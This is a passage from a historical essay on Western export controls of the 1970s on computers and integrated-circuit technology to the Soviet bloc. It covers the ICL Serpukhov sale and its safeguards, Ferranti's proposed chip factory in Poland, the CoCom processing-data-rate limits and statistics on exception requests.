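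The British government told Parliament very little. In January Reginald Maudling, answering for Heath, said only that discussions were continuing (Hansard, 1971). By March MPs knew roughly what the Americans wanted. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP, asked Heath whether Nixon was insisting on a right of on-site inspection and limits on how the computers operated. Dalyell put the value of the sale at $24 million, about double the figure Heath later gave. Heath replied that governments did not usually disclose such discussions (Hansard, 1 March 1971). Officials in Washington were divided over how to tell if the Soviets were using computer components for military purposes, and Dalyell asked the Ministry of Defence whether it had studied this. The minister, Lord Balniel, did not answer the question, saying only that the government took strategic and security factors fully into account in every licence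 application (Hansard).

The Under Secretaries Committee's report, dated 16 March, gave a divided recommendation, and its acting chairman sent it to Nixon two days later. Heath also sent Nixon an urgent telegram on 16 March, recalling the conversation at Camp David. Nixon did not reply until 12 May, when he wrote to Heath that an arrangement "should be possible". An instruction to the committee the next day made approval conditional on Britain's agreement to implement the safeguards effectively.

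Officials needed another six weeks to settle the details. The United States formally withdrew its objection on 25 June, and on 2 July Heath announced the outcome in a written answer to Parliament. He said the contract would contain conditions designed to ensure that the Soviets used the computers solely for peaceful purposes (Hansard, 2 July 1971), but he did not describe the conditions.

### What Britain gave in return

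Nixon approved the sale with the safeguards, but he also asked Britain to support continued "tight controls" on computers and technology in the next CoCom list review, according to *Swimming with the coelacanth*. This request conflicted with Britain's aim of shortening the list.

*Swimming with the coelacanth* presents this as a poor bargain, in which Britain accepted American dominance over the control of know-how in return for a minor gain in trade. That judgement may be too harsh. A sale of more than £5 million was large for ICL, and nobody had defined "tight", so Britain had as much room to interpret the term as the Americans had with the 1969 understanding. However, the request linked one company's sale to British policy on the whole embargo list, and the British government expected to need more American favours, so it could not easily ignore the request.

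### Why Washington gave way

Cain gives Heath's personal appeal much of the credit, arguing that the telegram jogged the president's memory. The appeal in December did reopen the case. The Americans had objected in November, and there is no evidence that they would have reconsidered so soon without Heath's pressure. The telegram's effect is harder to judge. It came too late to influence the committee's report, but the committee had failed to agree, so the decision fell to Nixon, who had made the promise. His two-month delay suggests that the telegram did not settle the matter at once.

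The Serpukhov decision also partly supports Cain's view that the United States tolerated British sales of slower computers to keep Britain in CoCom. The 1906A was powerful by Soviet standards but much slower than the CDC 6600, which the United States had refused to let its American manufacturer sell. Nixon's request about the list review is easier to explain if he saw the sale as a concession to an ally whose cooperation he wanted. Britain had no comparable claim on him when the objection was a matter only for American officials. The personal and alliance explanations therefore overlap, since Heath's appeal worked because he led a government that the United States needed in Paris.

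Of the explanations for the sale, détente, the attempt to improve relations with the Soviet Union, has the weakest direct evidence. In late May Kissinger told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that Nixon would authorise the British sale, along with some American machine tools and a contract for the gear-cutting company Gleason. Dobrynin said the computer would have great symbolic significance. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1971) records Kissinger's explanation that he called the meeting because he had learned the decision on the computer was already made and he "at least wanted to get some political credit". If the sale had been a planned gesture to Moscow, Kissinger would presumably have arranged to trade it for something. Better relations may have made the approval less controversial, but he added the diplomatic purpose after the decision was made.

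The safeguards alone do not explain the change either. The first catalogue of them existed in November 1969, yet the United States still refused both the CDC 6600 and the 1906As in 1970. By March 1971, however, Nixon had a more reassuring assessment from a panel of experts convened by the Office of Science and Technology. The panel had studied the Serpukhov case and concluded that the risk of secret misuse was low, though it could not be eliminated. Nixon probably wanted to approve the sale because of Heath's appeal, and the panel's report let him justify it with a technical answer to the Defense Department's objections.

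### What the safeguards required

Before the Serpukhov sale, the United States already demanded special assurances about how buyers would use advanced computers, even for exports to France, an ally that was developing its own nuclear weapons. In *Redefinition of Advanced Computers* (1971), Kissinger recorded Nixon's decision to require these assurances only for machines that could move more than 200 million bits per second. At Serpukhov, the Americans also wanted Westerners to check on Soviet territory that the buyer was keeping its promise.

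ICL had to keep engineers at the site, at a cost to the company of between £60,000 and £80,000 a year. If the whole order was worth about £5 million, that came to between 1.2 and 1.6 per cent of its value every year. The exact terms varied from one sale to another, but Daniels identifies five main measures that governments used during the 1970s, drawing on this case and those that followed it:

- Western specialists had free access to the computer for a fixed number of years, sometimes as many as ten. They usually visited every month for the largest machines and every quarter for smaller ones, and reported to the government of the exporting country.
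- The buyer recorded the computer's calculations, down to fractions of a second, and handed the records to the local American embassy for intelligence analysts to examine.
- If a computer seemed too powerful for its declared purpose, the seller had to reduce its capacity.
- The buyer could keep only a limited stock of spare parts. Large computers broke down often, so the seller could eventually stop one from working by withholding parts.
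- In exceptional cases, the seller's employees stayed at the site permanently.

The first two measures and the last were ways to detect misuse. The limit on spare parts gave the West some power to respond to it, which a written assurance could not do. Reducing a machine's capacity helped prevent misuse by leaving the buyer less spare computing time to divert.

According to Daniels, the Soviet Union accepted the arrangement in 1971 without protest. This was surprising, because the Soviets refused to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect nuclear facilities on their territory until 1986. When a West German company wanted to sell them a reactor in the mid-1970s, the United States made IAEA safeguards a condition of its consent in CoCom. Kissinger reported to President Ford in *FRG Reactor Sale to the USSR* that Chancellor Schmidt had put the request to the Soviet leaders in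 Moscow and they had refused. The Soviets needed foreign computers badly enough to admit foreign staff, and they may have found a computer company's engineers easier to tolerate than international inspectors.

### Whether they could have detected weapons work

The American panel did not expect the safeguards to catch every misuse. It estimated that secret work would be worthwhile only if the Soviets diverted around 25 per cent of the computer's capacity for two years or more, and that foreign specialists at the institute would probably notice diversion on that scale.

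A later figure from CDC allows a rough check of the first half of this estimate. In 1977 the company told Congress that nuclear work for the US government had taken the equivalent of 450 hours on its Cyber 76, which had a PDR about sixteen times that of the 1906A. Judging by PDR alone, the same work would have taken a 1906A about 7,400 hours, or ten months of continuous running, and more than three years if it had used a quarter of the machine's time. PDR is a crude measure, and CDC gave the figure while seeking approval for a sale. Some useful weapons calculations were also surely much shorter, although the Soviets could have run many of those on a BESM-6. Still, the comparison suggests that the panel's threshold was reasonable for large calculations.

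The second half of the estimate depended on the site. Serpukhov had signed an agreement with CERN in 1967, and Western scientists, including Americans, took part in experiments there. They knew how much computing the physics required and would have noticed if their own work was waiting for machine time. But the institute legitimately needed to run long, complicated numerical calculations, so a weapons program would have been less conspicuous there than at an airline. The usage records could show how long a job had run, but an analyst still had to work out its purpose.

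Critics also doubted that companies would report violations. In February 1976 a Defense Department panel under J. Fred Bucy, a Texas Instruments executive, pointed out that the seller was responsible for reporting violations by its own customer. A company that hoped for more orders had a reason to keep quiet, and its employees in the Soviet Union had no diplomatic protection. Having a government pay for the inspectors might have reduced this serious weakness. According to Daniels, however, the Bucy panel could not cite a case in which the Soviets had broken a safeguards agreement. That record counts in the system's favour only if the companies' reports can be trusted.

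### A model for later sales

American companies saw the Serpukhov decision as an opportunity and began looking for Soviet customers of their own. In March 1974 Kissinger signed a secret memorandum that turned the British case into general policy. It raised the limit on computing power for routine sales and required buyers of larger computers to accept safeguards in their contracts. The text published by the US State Department also orders further study of safeguard procedures, so the administration evidently did not think the Serpukhov sale had settled how safeguards should work.

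The next important cases were an IBM computer for the Kama River truck factory and two Sperry-Univac machines for the airline Aeroflot. IBM was reluctant to ask its employees "to engage in surveillance", but accepted the conditions in March 1975. The agreements provided for resident engineers for three years, access at all times, monthly inspections and monthly reports on how the customer used its computing time. That spring the British and American governments revised the Serpukhov safeguards, which had been the original model, to match the American terms.

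CoCom members argued more about the cost of inspections than about the principle. The West German delegate calculated that five years of monthly visits would cost about 5 per cent of the value of a typical system. The British delegate said that quarterly inspections over ten years, at £1,500 each, would cost more than the seller's entire profit. The Americans thought both figures exaggerated and replied that this was "not a cost issue but a security issue". The companies had to pay in any case, so the dispute was partly about who should bear the cost of precautions the Americans wanted.

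Safeguards were also not always enough to get a sale approved. In September 1975 American officials refused to let IBM sell two large computers to Intourist, the Soviet travel agency, because they thought the system was too big to monitor. IBM offered a smaller computer, under safeguards similar to those for Kama and Aeroflot, and received a licence a year later. Under the agreement, which kept the 1971 threshold in another form, IBM's staff would stay until Intourist was using at least 75 per cent of the system for its declared purpose.

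American officials abandoned that threshold when CDC tried to sell a Cyber 76 to the Soviet weather service's centre in Moscow. CDC applied in August 1975 and proposed stricter safeguards than any before. Two of its employees would live in Moscow, and one would hold the only copy of operating software that CDC had written specially for the machine. Staff in the United States would monitor the computer over a communications line. A group of 26 government experts, led by the National Bureau of Standards, unanimously recommended refusal in June 1976. They argued that the Soviets could carry out a strategically significant calculation in repeated runs of 100 milliseconds, each too short to detect.

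CDC replied that accumulating even ten hours a month in this way would take 12,000 runs a day, which would be easy to see in the records. The arithmetic is correct, and the experts' argument is hard to accept unless the Soviets could also disguise the runs as part of the weather work. The Cyber 76 was more powerful than the 1906A, which justified more caution, but 100 milliseconds on it was equivalent to less than two seconds on the British machine. In 1971, officials had been willing to accept the risk that several hours a day would be diverted. By the time the Commerce Department refused the Cyber 76 licence on 23 June 1977, détente was failing and the government's experts were no longer willing to accept a risk merely because it was low.

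## Ferranti's plan to build a chip factory in Poland, 1971–72

In the autumn of 1971, a few months after the United States withdrew its objection to the Serpukhov computers, Britain asked CoCom to let Ferranti supply Poland with a factory for integrated circuits. An integrated circuit is a chip that holds many transistors and their wiring on a single piece of silicon. According to *Swimming with the coelacanth*, Ferranti's plan covered the plant "and the transfer of know how", which meant teaching the Poles to run the factory. The United States objected in Paris, and by December the British had taken the case to Nixon.

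Britain's earlier promises made the request awkward. In June 1969 it had agreed to export no computer technology or know-how, and Nixon had asked it to support "tight controls" on technology when he gave way over Serpukhov. The Poles said they wanted the chips for television sets and desk calculators, which the 1969 promise clearly did not cover, but also for small computers, which it might.

### Why a factory worried Washington more than a computer

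The computers at Serpukhov were in a known place, so ICL's engineers could watch them, and the company could withhold spare parts. A factory could produce chips for any number of machines, and its staff would keep what they had learned even if the West stopped helping.

Samuels explained the military stakes to Nixon in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries* (March 1972). Chips made electronic equipment smaller, cheaper and more reliable, and reduced the power it needed. These qualities suited the guidance, control and communications systems of strategic weapons, which have to work in extreme conditions. Samuels credited chips with much of the American lead in the quality of such weapons.

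The Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had begun research on chips late and had not based their military electronics on them. They could make chips in laboratories and pilot plants, but their attempts at mass production had failed. An arms industry needs large numbers of identical, reliable chips at a bearable cost, which a laboratory that throws away most of what it makes cannot supply. Either Ferranti's proposal or a similar French one would have taken Poland from the pilot stage to mass production and helped it advance to circuits of greater strategic importance. The Soviet Union could then have learned the process from the Poles or bought their chips.

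Samuels estimated that the Eastern Bloc was at least five years behind the United States in mass-producing and using chips. In 1966, a Polish government committee had similarly judged that Poland was five years behind the leading countries in producing semiconductors and electronic components, and it expected the gap to grow. Some Western equipment had already reached the Eastern Bloc illegally without closing the gap, which suggests that machines were of limited use without people who knew how to run them.

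Ferranti had learned the semiconductor business from people as well as documents. In the 1950s it bought a licence from Bell Laboratories, the American research centre that invented the transistor. It also sent engineers to work there, and Bell's leading authority on silicon came to Ferranti's laboratory. China may have learned to make chips with less help. According to Samuels, it had illegally obtained Japanese equipment that should have enabled it to make chips for modern weapons, but he had no solid evidence of how many it was producing.

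The American rules on finished chips were much looser. While Nixon was considering the Polish case, the Commerce Department was reviewing an American firm's application to sell Bulgaria $10.5 million of non-military chips for desk calculators. The existing rules allowed the department to approve the sale. The order was worth more than either of the plants proposed for Poland, but Bulgaria would have had to buy from the West again whenever it needed more chips.

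### The earlier French proposal

France had been pursuing the Polish market for longer. *Information Memorandum From Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the National Security Council Staff* records his conversation in August 1969 with a French diplomat who wanted American consent for a transistor deal. The diplomat argued that if the West lost the contract, the Poles would become dependent on the Soviets. Sonnenfeldt, who advised Kissinger on Europe, called these "all old points".

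Nixon agreed that October to let France export transistor technology, and in June 1970 the French asked to add integrated circuits. Davis and Kissinger (1971), in *French Proposal to Manufacture Integrated Circuits in Poland*, put the value of the whole industrial deal at $100 million. When the United States opposed the second phase, the French invited American experts to inspect the Grenoble plant that France intended to copy. The French said the plant had two production lines, one for military-quality chips and one for lower-grade civilian chips, and that Poland would get only the civilian line.

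An American expert visited, but officials in Washington disagreed about what his report implied. The State Department favoured approval because a refusal would damage relations with France. The defense secretary, Melvin Laird, argued that the plant would help Poland and the Soviet Union make large numbers of cheap, high-quality chips for military use, and the CIA supported his analysis. The commerce secretary, Maurice Stans, also thought the security risk was serious. He added that the government could hardly approve a foreign sale while keeping American producers out of the same market.

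Kissinger sided with Laird and Stans, though not only on security grounds. He told Nixon that the French had not cooperated enough recently, especially over Southeast Asia, to merit approval on political grounds. This implies that a more helpful ally might have received approval. Nixon rejected the French request in March 1971.

### The arguments in Washington

By early 1972 both Britain and France wanted Nixon to reconsider. The French proposal, from the electronics company Thomson-CSF, was worth $7–8 million and the British one $6 million. Ferranti's technology was slightly more advanced, but Samuels did not think the difference justified treating the proposals differently. American officials were unsure whether the two firms were competing. They thought Poland might be able to afford only one plant, although two would improve its chances of mastering mass production.

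The British and French argued that Poland would achieve mass production by itself within several years. They said it was better to help Poland under controls than to refuse and push it into closer cooperation with the Soviet electronics industry. Their forecast was more optimistic than that of the Polish committee, which in 1966 had expected the country to fall further behind. Their warning about closer cooperation also depended on the Soviets having something useful to offer. The allies said they did, because the Soviet Union already had the technology. Soviet industry could make chips in small numbers, but Samuels's evidence was that it could not yet mass-produce them.

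The three departments that advised Nixon drew different conclusions. The State Department recommended approving both Polish projects, along with exports to Romania up to the same technical level, on four conditions:

- Poland and Romania would promise not to pass on the technology.
- They would not export finished chips to other communist countries without prior authorization.
- They would use the chips only for peaceful purposes.
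- Britain and France would support continued denial of chip-making technology to other communist countries, and of anything more advanced to these two.

The Commerce Department wanted to refuse the technology and equipment but relax CoCom's rules on finished chips for civilian use. This would have kept the manufacturing process from the Eastern Bloc while benefiting American firms, which were competitive sellers of finished chips. The British and French already suspected that the American objections were meant to stifle European competitors. The Commerce proposal gave them some grounds for that suspicion, but the CIA, which had no commercial interest in chip sales, had supported the security case in 1971.

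The Defense Department also recommended refusal, and advised Nixon to rely as little as possible on other governments' assurances. That advice was reasonable, because the State Department's conditions, unlike the Serpukhov safeguards, included no inspection. Nobody could easily have checked what a Polish engineer told a Soviet colleague, or traced thousands of chips after they left the factory.

### Jobs, threats and the Romanian precedent

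Ferranti told the British government that an American refusal might force it to give up microelectronics, with the loss of 1,500 jobs in Lancashire. Heath's government raised the case with the Americans in Bermuda as a matter of interest "at the highest level in London", according to *Export of Integrated Circuit Technology to Eastern Europe* (Kissinger and Sonnenfeldt, 1972). American officials noticed that Lancashire was politically important to Heath's Conservative Party.

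Samuels was not persuaded by the economic argument, because the Polish orders were small compared with the total turnover of Ferranti and Thomson-CSF. But Ferranti's order should have been compared with the sales of its chip business, which was losing almost £300,000 a year. The Polish contract was worth $6 million, or about £2.3 million, while the chip business had sales of only about £1.7 million in the year to March 1971.

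The dispute became public in March. Hansard (1972) records the Labour MP Renée Short complaining that Ferranti had been prevented from fulfilling a £4 million order, far more than the American figure. She found it galling that American circuits went to Eastern Europe while the Americans stopped British exports. Frank Allaun, another Labour MP, said engineering workers in south-east Lancashire, where unemployment was serious, thought the government was still living in the Cold War. The minister, Anthony Grant, replied that controls brought "both debits and credits" and that Britain benefited on balance.

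In private the British went further, implying that they might have to license the plant without CoCom's consent. They had discussed doing the same for the Gosplan computer in 1969. There was talk in London of the CoCom system collapsing.

The French threat was more credible, because France had already defied CoCom. In 1969 it told the United States that it would help Romania make the IRIS-50 computer and its integrated circuits, but it refused to submit the project to the committee. The Americans could only try to obstruct the work. They objected when other members wanted to sell equipment that seemed intended for the same factory, and in 1971 the Commerce Department refused to let an American firm supply $200,000 of chip-testing equipment. The Romanians asked the Americans to review that decision. American officials thought Romania less likely than Poland to leak technology to Moscow, but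 they could hardly approve an American sale to Romania while blocking a similar British sale to Poland.

Samuels warned that France might now ignore CoCom again, or retaliate against American electronics imports. The French had said they must sign their contract by 31 March. But if the United States gave in, smaller members might see that political pressure worked and demand concessions of their own. Samuels reported an argument that risking British and French violations would do less harm than endorsing the sales. CoCom had survived violations before, but formal approval would make it harder for the United States to defend other controls.

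### Nixon's decision and Heath's reply

Nixon decided on 29 March 1972, two days before the French deadline. The Nixon Library lists that day's order as National Security Decision Memorandum 159, on exports of integrated circuit technology to Poland and Romania. Kissinger (1972), in *Letter From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told the French foreign minister, Maurice Schumann, that the president had lifted the American objection. Before France concluded the sale, Nixon wanted Poland to give three assurances, which matched the State Department's first three conditions. He also hoped that France would keep helping to prevent other communist countries from gaining the ability to make chips.

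Britain also got a favourable decision, and Nixon asked it for similar commitments. Heath replied on 30 March that it would be difficult to get Poland to promise not to re-export finished chips to other communist countries. Those countries were Poland's main trading partners, so it probably did not want to lose them as customers. Heath did not respond to Nixon's hope that Britain would continue to oppose exports of chip-making equipment elsewhere in the bloc. He therefore made no commitment on either request, though he did not refuse outright.

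Sonnenfeldt told Kissinger on 3 April that the State Department's draft answer was inadequate, partly because it did not convey "the irritation we feel at the pressure tactics" the British had used. He also wanted it to say clearly that Britain should at least try again for the assurances. The message of 4 April was much milder. Nixon (1972), in *Message From President Nixon to British Prime Minister Heath*, wrote that CoCom should now deal with the assurances, since they had longer-term implications for the controls. He agreed with Heath that the committee had served a useful purpose for 22 years. Nixon had given up his objection before he had the promises he wanted in return, which left him little to bargain with.

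His order of 29 March also called for a basic study of CoCom's future. Johnson (1973), in *Memorandum From the Acting Chairman of the National Security Council Under Secretaries*, reported the results the following January. All the agencies thought CoCom had been effective but was threatened by the difficulty of keeping the allies' cooperation. The State and Commerce Departments wanted to cut the embargo list to the minimum that strategic analysis could justify. The Defense Department replied that the United States had just agreed to a sharp reduction and that such concessions did not appease the allies. Heath's reply about the Polish assurances was a recent example that supported the Defense Department's argument.

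### What became of the factory

It is not clear whether Britain licensed the plant or Ferranti built it. On 27 April 1972, four weeks after Nixon's decision, an MP asked for news of the deal. The surviving part of the answer, in Hansard's *Ferranti contract Poland*, still refers to a "proposed contract".

Later evidence from Poland does not settle the matter. A Polish engineer writing in Elektronika Praktyczna (2019) recalled that by 1973 the Warsaw microelectronics centre CEMI had spent many months negotiating two licences with Fairchild, an American chip maker. One was for large-scale integrated circuits, which hold many more components than earlier chips. The Poles may have wanted a replacement for Ferranti's technology or something more advanced. CEMI's sales catalogue *Elementy półprzewodnikowe i układy scalone 88/89* shows that Poland was making several kinds of integrated circuit by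 the late 1980s, but not where the technology came from.

Ferranti stayed in microelectronics and moved into chips designed for individual customers. The government supported this work from 1973, and by the early 1980s it was very profitable. Ferranti's warning about Lancashire may have been sincere in 1971, but the company had more options than the warning implied.

### Whether knowledge was the main target

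Daniels and the historian John Krige argue in *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* (2022) that American export controls were meant mainly to control knowledge and only secondarily physical goods. Much of the Polish case supports them. The Commerce Department was willing to let the Eastern Bloc buy more chips as long as nobody taught it to make them, and in 1976 the Bucy panel recommended concentrating controls on know-how in general. Alex Wellerstein, one of the reviewers brought together by Epstein and colleagues, places such controls in a grey zone between public and secret knowledge. Ferranti's expertise fell in that zone, because the basic principles of integrated circuits were public but nobody could have set up a production line just by reading the scientific literature.

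However, Nixon approved the transfer of this knowledge against the advice of two of the three departments, after two allies had pressed him hard and without first securing the assurances he wanted. He had refused it a year earlier, partly because France was being unhelpful over Southeast Asia. His security officials probably wanted to protect know-how most, but Nixon weighed it against relations with allies, as he had with the Serpukhov computers. The case also fits a criticism by Mark Wilson, another reviewer, that the book pays too little attention to knowledge that moved by routes other than from the United States to its rivals.

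In *Swimming with the coelacanth*, the historian Jon Agar tests the thesis against British files and accepts about half of it. He agrees that British officials understood the embargo as a control on knowledge, as they had warned manufacturers in the published list. But he finds that the British complained mainly about lost trade and American interference, rather than about knowledge control. Christopher Ewart-Biggs, a British diplomat in Paris, called CoCom "a kind of bureaucratic coelacanth", after the living-fossil fish, and thought it made Soviet weapons only marginally more expensive. Agar therefore only partly accepts the claim that the controls expressed American dominance over the allies.

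The Ferranti dispute mostly bears him out, since ministers and MPs in London talked about jobs and American competition. In Washington, though, the British did argue about knowledge. They sent a group of experts to persuade the Americans that the transfer was harmless, and claimed that the Soviets already had the technology. British officials seem to have accepted that know-how was legitimate to control, while disagreeing about how much was still worth protecting.

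## How powerful a computer could be sold: the limits of the 1970s

CoCom handled more than a thousand requests for exceptions a year in the mid-1970s, so its members could not argue over every computer as they had over the two for Serpukhov. They needed a number that officials could calculate from a manual and compare with a limit. In 1959 the West Germans had suggested using operating speed, and in the early 1960s exporters had counted memory stores. By 1974 the committee was using the processing data rate, or PDR. A computer with a low enough rate could be exported to the Eastern Bloc through a routine procedure, but a faster one had to be considered individually.

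### From a machine to a number

The processing data rate (PDR) is the number of bits (binary digits) that a processor handles in a typical operation divided by the time the operation takes, expressed in bits per second. *Issues in Interpreting the Export Administration Regulations' "Processing Data Rate"* (Lawrence, 1989), a critique written for the US Commerce Department, says that the definitions had evolved over 15 to 20 years. Hong Kong, then a British colony, printed a late version in its *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* (1988), and the 1970s wording may have differed in detail.

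Officials worked out two rates and used the higher. One was for fixed-point arithmetic, which in its simplest form is arithmetic on whole numbers. The other included floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for very large and very small quantities. The fixed-point formula in the *Import and Export (Strategic Commodities) Regulations* is:

PDR = (0.85A + 0.15M + 0.55N) ÷ (0.85a + 0.15m)

A and M are the lengths in bits of an add instruction and a multiply instruction, and N is the length in bits of the number that the instruction works on. The symbols a and m are the times taken by an addition and a multiplication. If these are in microseconds (millionths of a second), the result is in millions of bits per second. The weights assume a program with 85 additions for every 15 multiplications. For the other rate, officials assumed 85 fixed-point additions, nine floating-point additions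 and six floating-point multiplications in every hundred operations.

The ICL 1906A, the computer in the Serpukhov case, had 24-bit instructions and 24-bit words, so the numerator of the formula is 20.4 + 3.6 + 13.2 = 37.2 bits. The machine had a PDR of 44 million bits per second, so its average operation must have taken 37.2 ÷ 44, or about 0.85 microseconds. For illustration, an addition time of 0.6 microseconds and a multiplication time of 2.2 microseconds would give almost exactly this average. If the floating-point rate was the higher one, the average was only slightly longer, at 0.93 microseconds.

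To qualify under a limit of 32 million, the same design would have needed an average fixed-point time of at least 1.16 microseconds. In principle, a seller could bring a computer within the rules by slowing it down.

### What the rate left out

A fast processor with a small memory cannot hold a large problem, so the embargo rules needed separate limits for memory, discs and tapes. The PDR was a rough guide even for processors. Lawrence pointed out that officials based it on the shortest numbers a machine could handle, subject to a minimum, although many scientific calculations needed longer ones. They also counted only arithmetic, so a computer that was very good at searching or sorting text could have a low PDR.

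The rules for linked processors produced odder results. If several processors shared a memory, officials added the full rate of the fastest to three-quarters of the rate of each of the others. If each had its own memory, they rated each one separately. Lawrence tested this method against the 1987 American rules for China, under which a computer could qualify with either a rate of up to 155 million bits per second and a memory of up to 72 million bits, or a rate of up to 100 million bits per second and a memory of up to 134.5 million bits.

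| | Sixteen linked processors | Two processors sharing a memory |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of each processor (million bits per second) | 88 | 88 |
| Total memory (million bits) | 128 | 80 |
| Rate under the rules (million bits per second) | 88 | 88 + 66 = 154 |
| Within the limits for China? | Yes | No |

China could therefore buy the machine capable of far more useful work. The problem was less serious in the early 1970s, when most customers wanted one large processor.

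Software was a gap in the limits from the start. Two computers with the same PDR could do very different things depending on the programs their owners loaded. *U.S. Technology Exchange with the Soviet Union* (Wolf 1974), a RAND Corporation report published that August, listed "all computer software" among the goods that Americans could sell to the Soviet Union without control. That was probably an overstatement, because the government did restrict some specialised programs.

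In early 1975, officials reviewing an American proposal to sell Poland a Cyber 72 computer considered whether its plotter could draw the masks that manufacturers use to print circuits on chips. The State Department's *Cyber 72 Computer to Poland* (1975), a cable to the American mission in Paris, explained that the plotter was not accurate enough to make masks. With the right software, the plotter could print chip designs for checking, but the Poles would not receive that software.

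Officials who checked a system against the control limits could also overlook the part that posed a military risk. In 1970 the Commerce Department let an American company sell the Soviet Union five systems for finding oil by analysing seismic waves. Reviewers studied the software in detail and found that the equipment's speed and capacity were mostly well within the limits. According to the GAO's *Details of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983), a review by Congress's auditors, no official at any level recognised that the systems' array processors could also help to hunt submarines. The rules of the time treated array processors as ordinary computer equipment. The auditors could not tell whether officials had overlooked the processors' significance or did not know the new technology, although reports of its military uses had circulated widely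 in 1968.

### Nixon's decision of March 1974

The American government reconsidered its limits in 1973, during détente, and RAND's research was meant to contribute to that review. Wolf reported that relaxing the controls on large computers would bring only modest gains for American exporters and the Soviet economy. He also proposed a stricter test for controls. Americans were already selling the Soviets wheat, machinery for a truck plant and small computers, all of which freed Soviet resources for military use. He argued that a control made sense only if it withheld something of greater military importance than the resources these sales freed.

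Nixon's decision followed in the White House's *National Security Decision Memorandum 247* (1974), which Kissinger signed on 14 March. It raised the limit for routine sales from a PDR of 8 million bits per second to 32 million. The old limit had been hard to defend, because the Soviet Union's own BESM-6 had a PDR of 13 million. The new limit allowed routine sales of computers up to about two and a half times as powerful as the BESM-6, but ICL's 1906A was still too fast to qualify.

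An attachment set other limits for the same routine sales. The computer could have no more than 4.72 million bits of main memory, or about 590,000 characters, and no more than twelve magnetic tape units. Its links to distant terminals could carry only 9,600 bits per second in total. Officials left the disc limits blank, to be settled before the next list review. CoCom would automatically approve a computer within the limits after 28 days if the exporting government was satisfied about its use and the buyer and seller accepted end-use safeguards, including regular visits. Under the ordinary procedure, an undecided case could stay open week after week, so a fixed date would have helped exporters.

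Above a PDR of 32 million, the United States would consider each case separately and allow only "demonstrably peaceful applications". This meant judging whether a customer needed such a large computer, which the PDR did not measure. According to the GAO, officials considering IBM's sale to the Kama River truck factory found that they could not determine the right size of computer without relying on Soviet figures.

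Nixon kept the restrictions on know-how, including the means to design and produce computers, fast memories and electronic components. The White House restricted the know-how for some parts of a product but not others. An Eastern factory could learn to make the mechanism of a disc drive, for example, but not its magnetic heads, its positioning motors or the magnetic surface of the disc. It could also learn to assemble complete computers with a PDR of up to 8 million, to a maximum of 200 systems a year. Nixon removed all controls on electromechanical peripherals and on most of the technology for making them.

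The decision also put China on the same terms as the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe, which allowed it to buy more powerful computers. CoCom had dropped its stricter list for China in 1957, but the United States had continued to restrict computer sales to China more tightly. A week before the decision, Kissinger and Flanigan (1974) had announced in *National Security Decision Memorandum 246* that Chinese buyers would have to supply the same end-use paperwork as everyone else. Until then they had given this information only informally.

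### The list review of 1974–75

Nixon could not change CoCom's rules by himself, so he ordered his officials to turn these decisions into a full American position for the next list review. Johnson had predicted in January 1973 that the review would take place in late 1974 or early 1975, and it did.

CoCom published neither its decisions nor its debates, so it is not clear what the members agreed about computers or whether they accepted the figure of 32 million. The length of the embargo list doesn't show this either, since a single item covered every digital computer. Some indirect evidence comes from July 1978, when an MP asked which restrictions still applied to computer sales to China. The minister, Frank Judd, replied that they concerned performance and capacity, technology, and end use, according to Hansard (1978). Nixon's decision had the same structure, so the allies had probably accepted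 its general approach, though not necessarily its numbers.

Britain seems to have been willing to accept more checks on its customers in order to sell larger computers, provided the checks did not use up the profit. It had already agreed with the United States, outside CoCom, to supply fuller information about the customer when it asked for exceptions, although no CoCom rule required this. When CoCom argued over inspections, Britain had objected to the expense rather than the idea.

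### What the exceptions show

Whatever limits the review set, the trade grew quickly. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, the study by the Office of Technology Assessment, gives the value of the computers that CoCom approved as exceptions:

| Year | Approved computers ($ million) | Share of all approved exceptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 21 | 23 |
| 1972 | 66 | 39 |
| 1973 | 80 | 50 |
| 1974 | 120 | 66 |
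| 1975 | 147 | 64 |
| 1976 | 123 | 52 |
| 1977 | 168 | 63 |

The value rose eightfold in six years, before adjusting for inflation. The figures leave out four very large cases from 1973–75, none of which led to an export. The percentages are approximate, because another table in the same study gives a total of $119 million for all approved exceptions in 1974, which is less than the figure used here for computers alone. On either table's figures, computers made up at least half the value of approved exceptions from 1973 onwards.

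The United States, which wanted the strictest embargo, was also the largest user of exceptions. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* attributes this to the American lead in computing, since American firms were often the preferred supplier and sometimes the only one. They accounted for about two in every five requests:

| Year | Requests | Of these, American | Approved | Refused | Withdrawn | Pending |
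|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1,380 | 567 | 1,243 | 12 | 16 | 109 |
| 1975 | 1,798 | 798 | 1,646 | 22 | 36 | 94 |
| 1976 | 1,057 | 457 | 884 | 36 | 36 | 101 |
| 1977 | 1,087 | 419 | 836 | 31 | 44 | 176 |

CoCom refused 101 requests in these four years, and none of them was American. In 1977 the United States objected in 30 of the 31 cases that failed. The table leaves out cases in which Washington turned down its own companies before they reached CoCom, as it did with CDC's Cyber 76, so the figures are better evidence of who enforced the embargo in CoCom than of who lost most by it. An ally looking at them could still easily have concluded that the Americans were applying the rules to everyone but themselves.

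The low number of refusals also understates how restrictive the system was, because a government that expected to lose could withdraw its request. In 1976 members withdrew requests worth $187 million, of which only $1 million was American. This was more than the $162 million approved. Some customers may have changed their minds, but one later withdrawal was clearly connected to an objection. In 1978 the United States asked to sell a laser with welding equipment to the Zil car plant in Moscow. According to the GAO, another member objected because the Americans had recently blocked its own request to sell the same kind of equipment to the same plant. The Americans then withdrew their request.

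Delay was a more common complaint than refusal. Even small sales could require a separate case. In December 1973, West Germany was using an urgency procedure to send the Soviet Union a single Hewlett-Packard computer system worth $60,000, according to the State Department's *German Computer System to USSR* (1973). By 1977, about one request in six was still pending when the annual figures were compiled, twice the proportion in 1974. A presidential task force found that needing CoCom's approval added an average of 40 days to American exporters' applications.

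### The Bucy report

While officials were processing these requests, the Defense Department was coming to believe that they were controlling the wrong thing. In its February 1976 report, the Bucy panel argued that controls should concentrate on know-how, especially the knowledge needed to design and manufacture advanced products. The argument resembled the case against Ferranti's chip plant, and Nixon's 1974 decision already included a version of it, but the panel wanted to make it the embargo's main principle.

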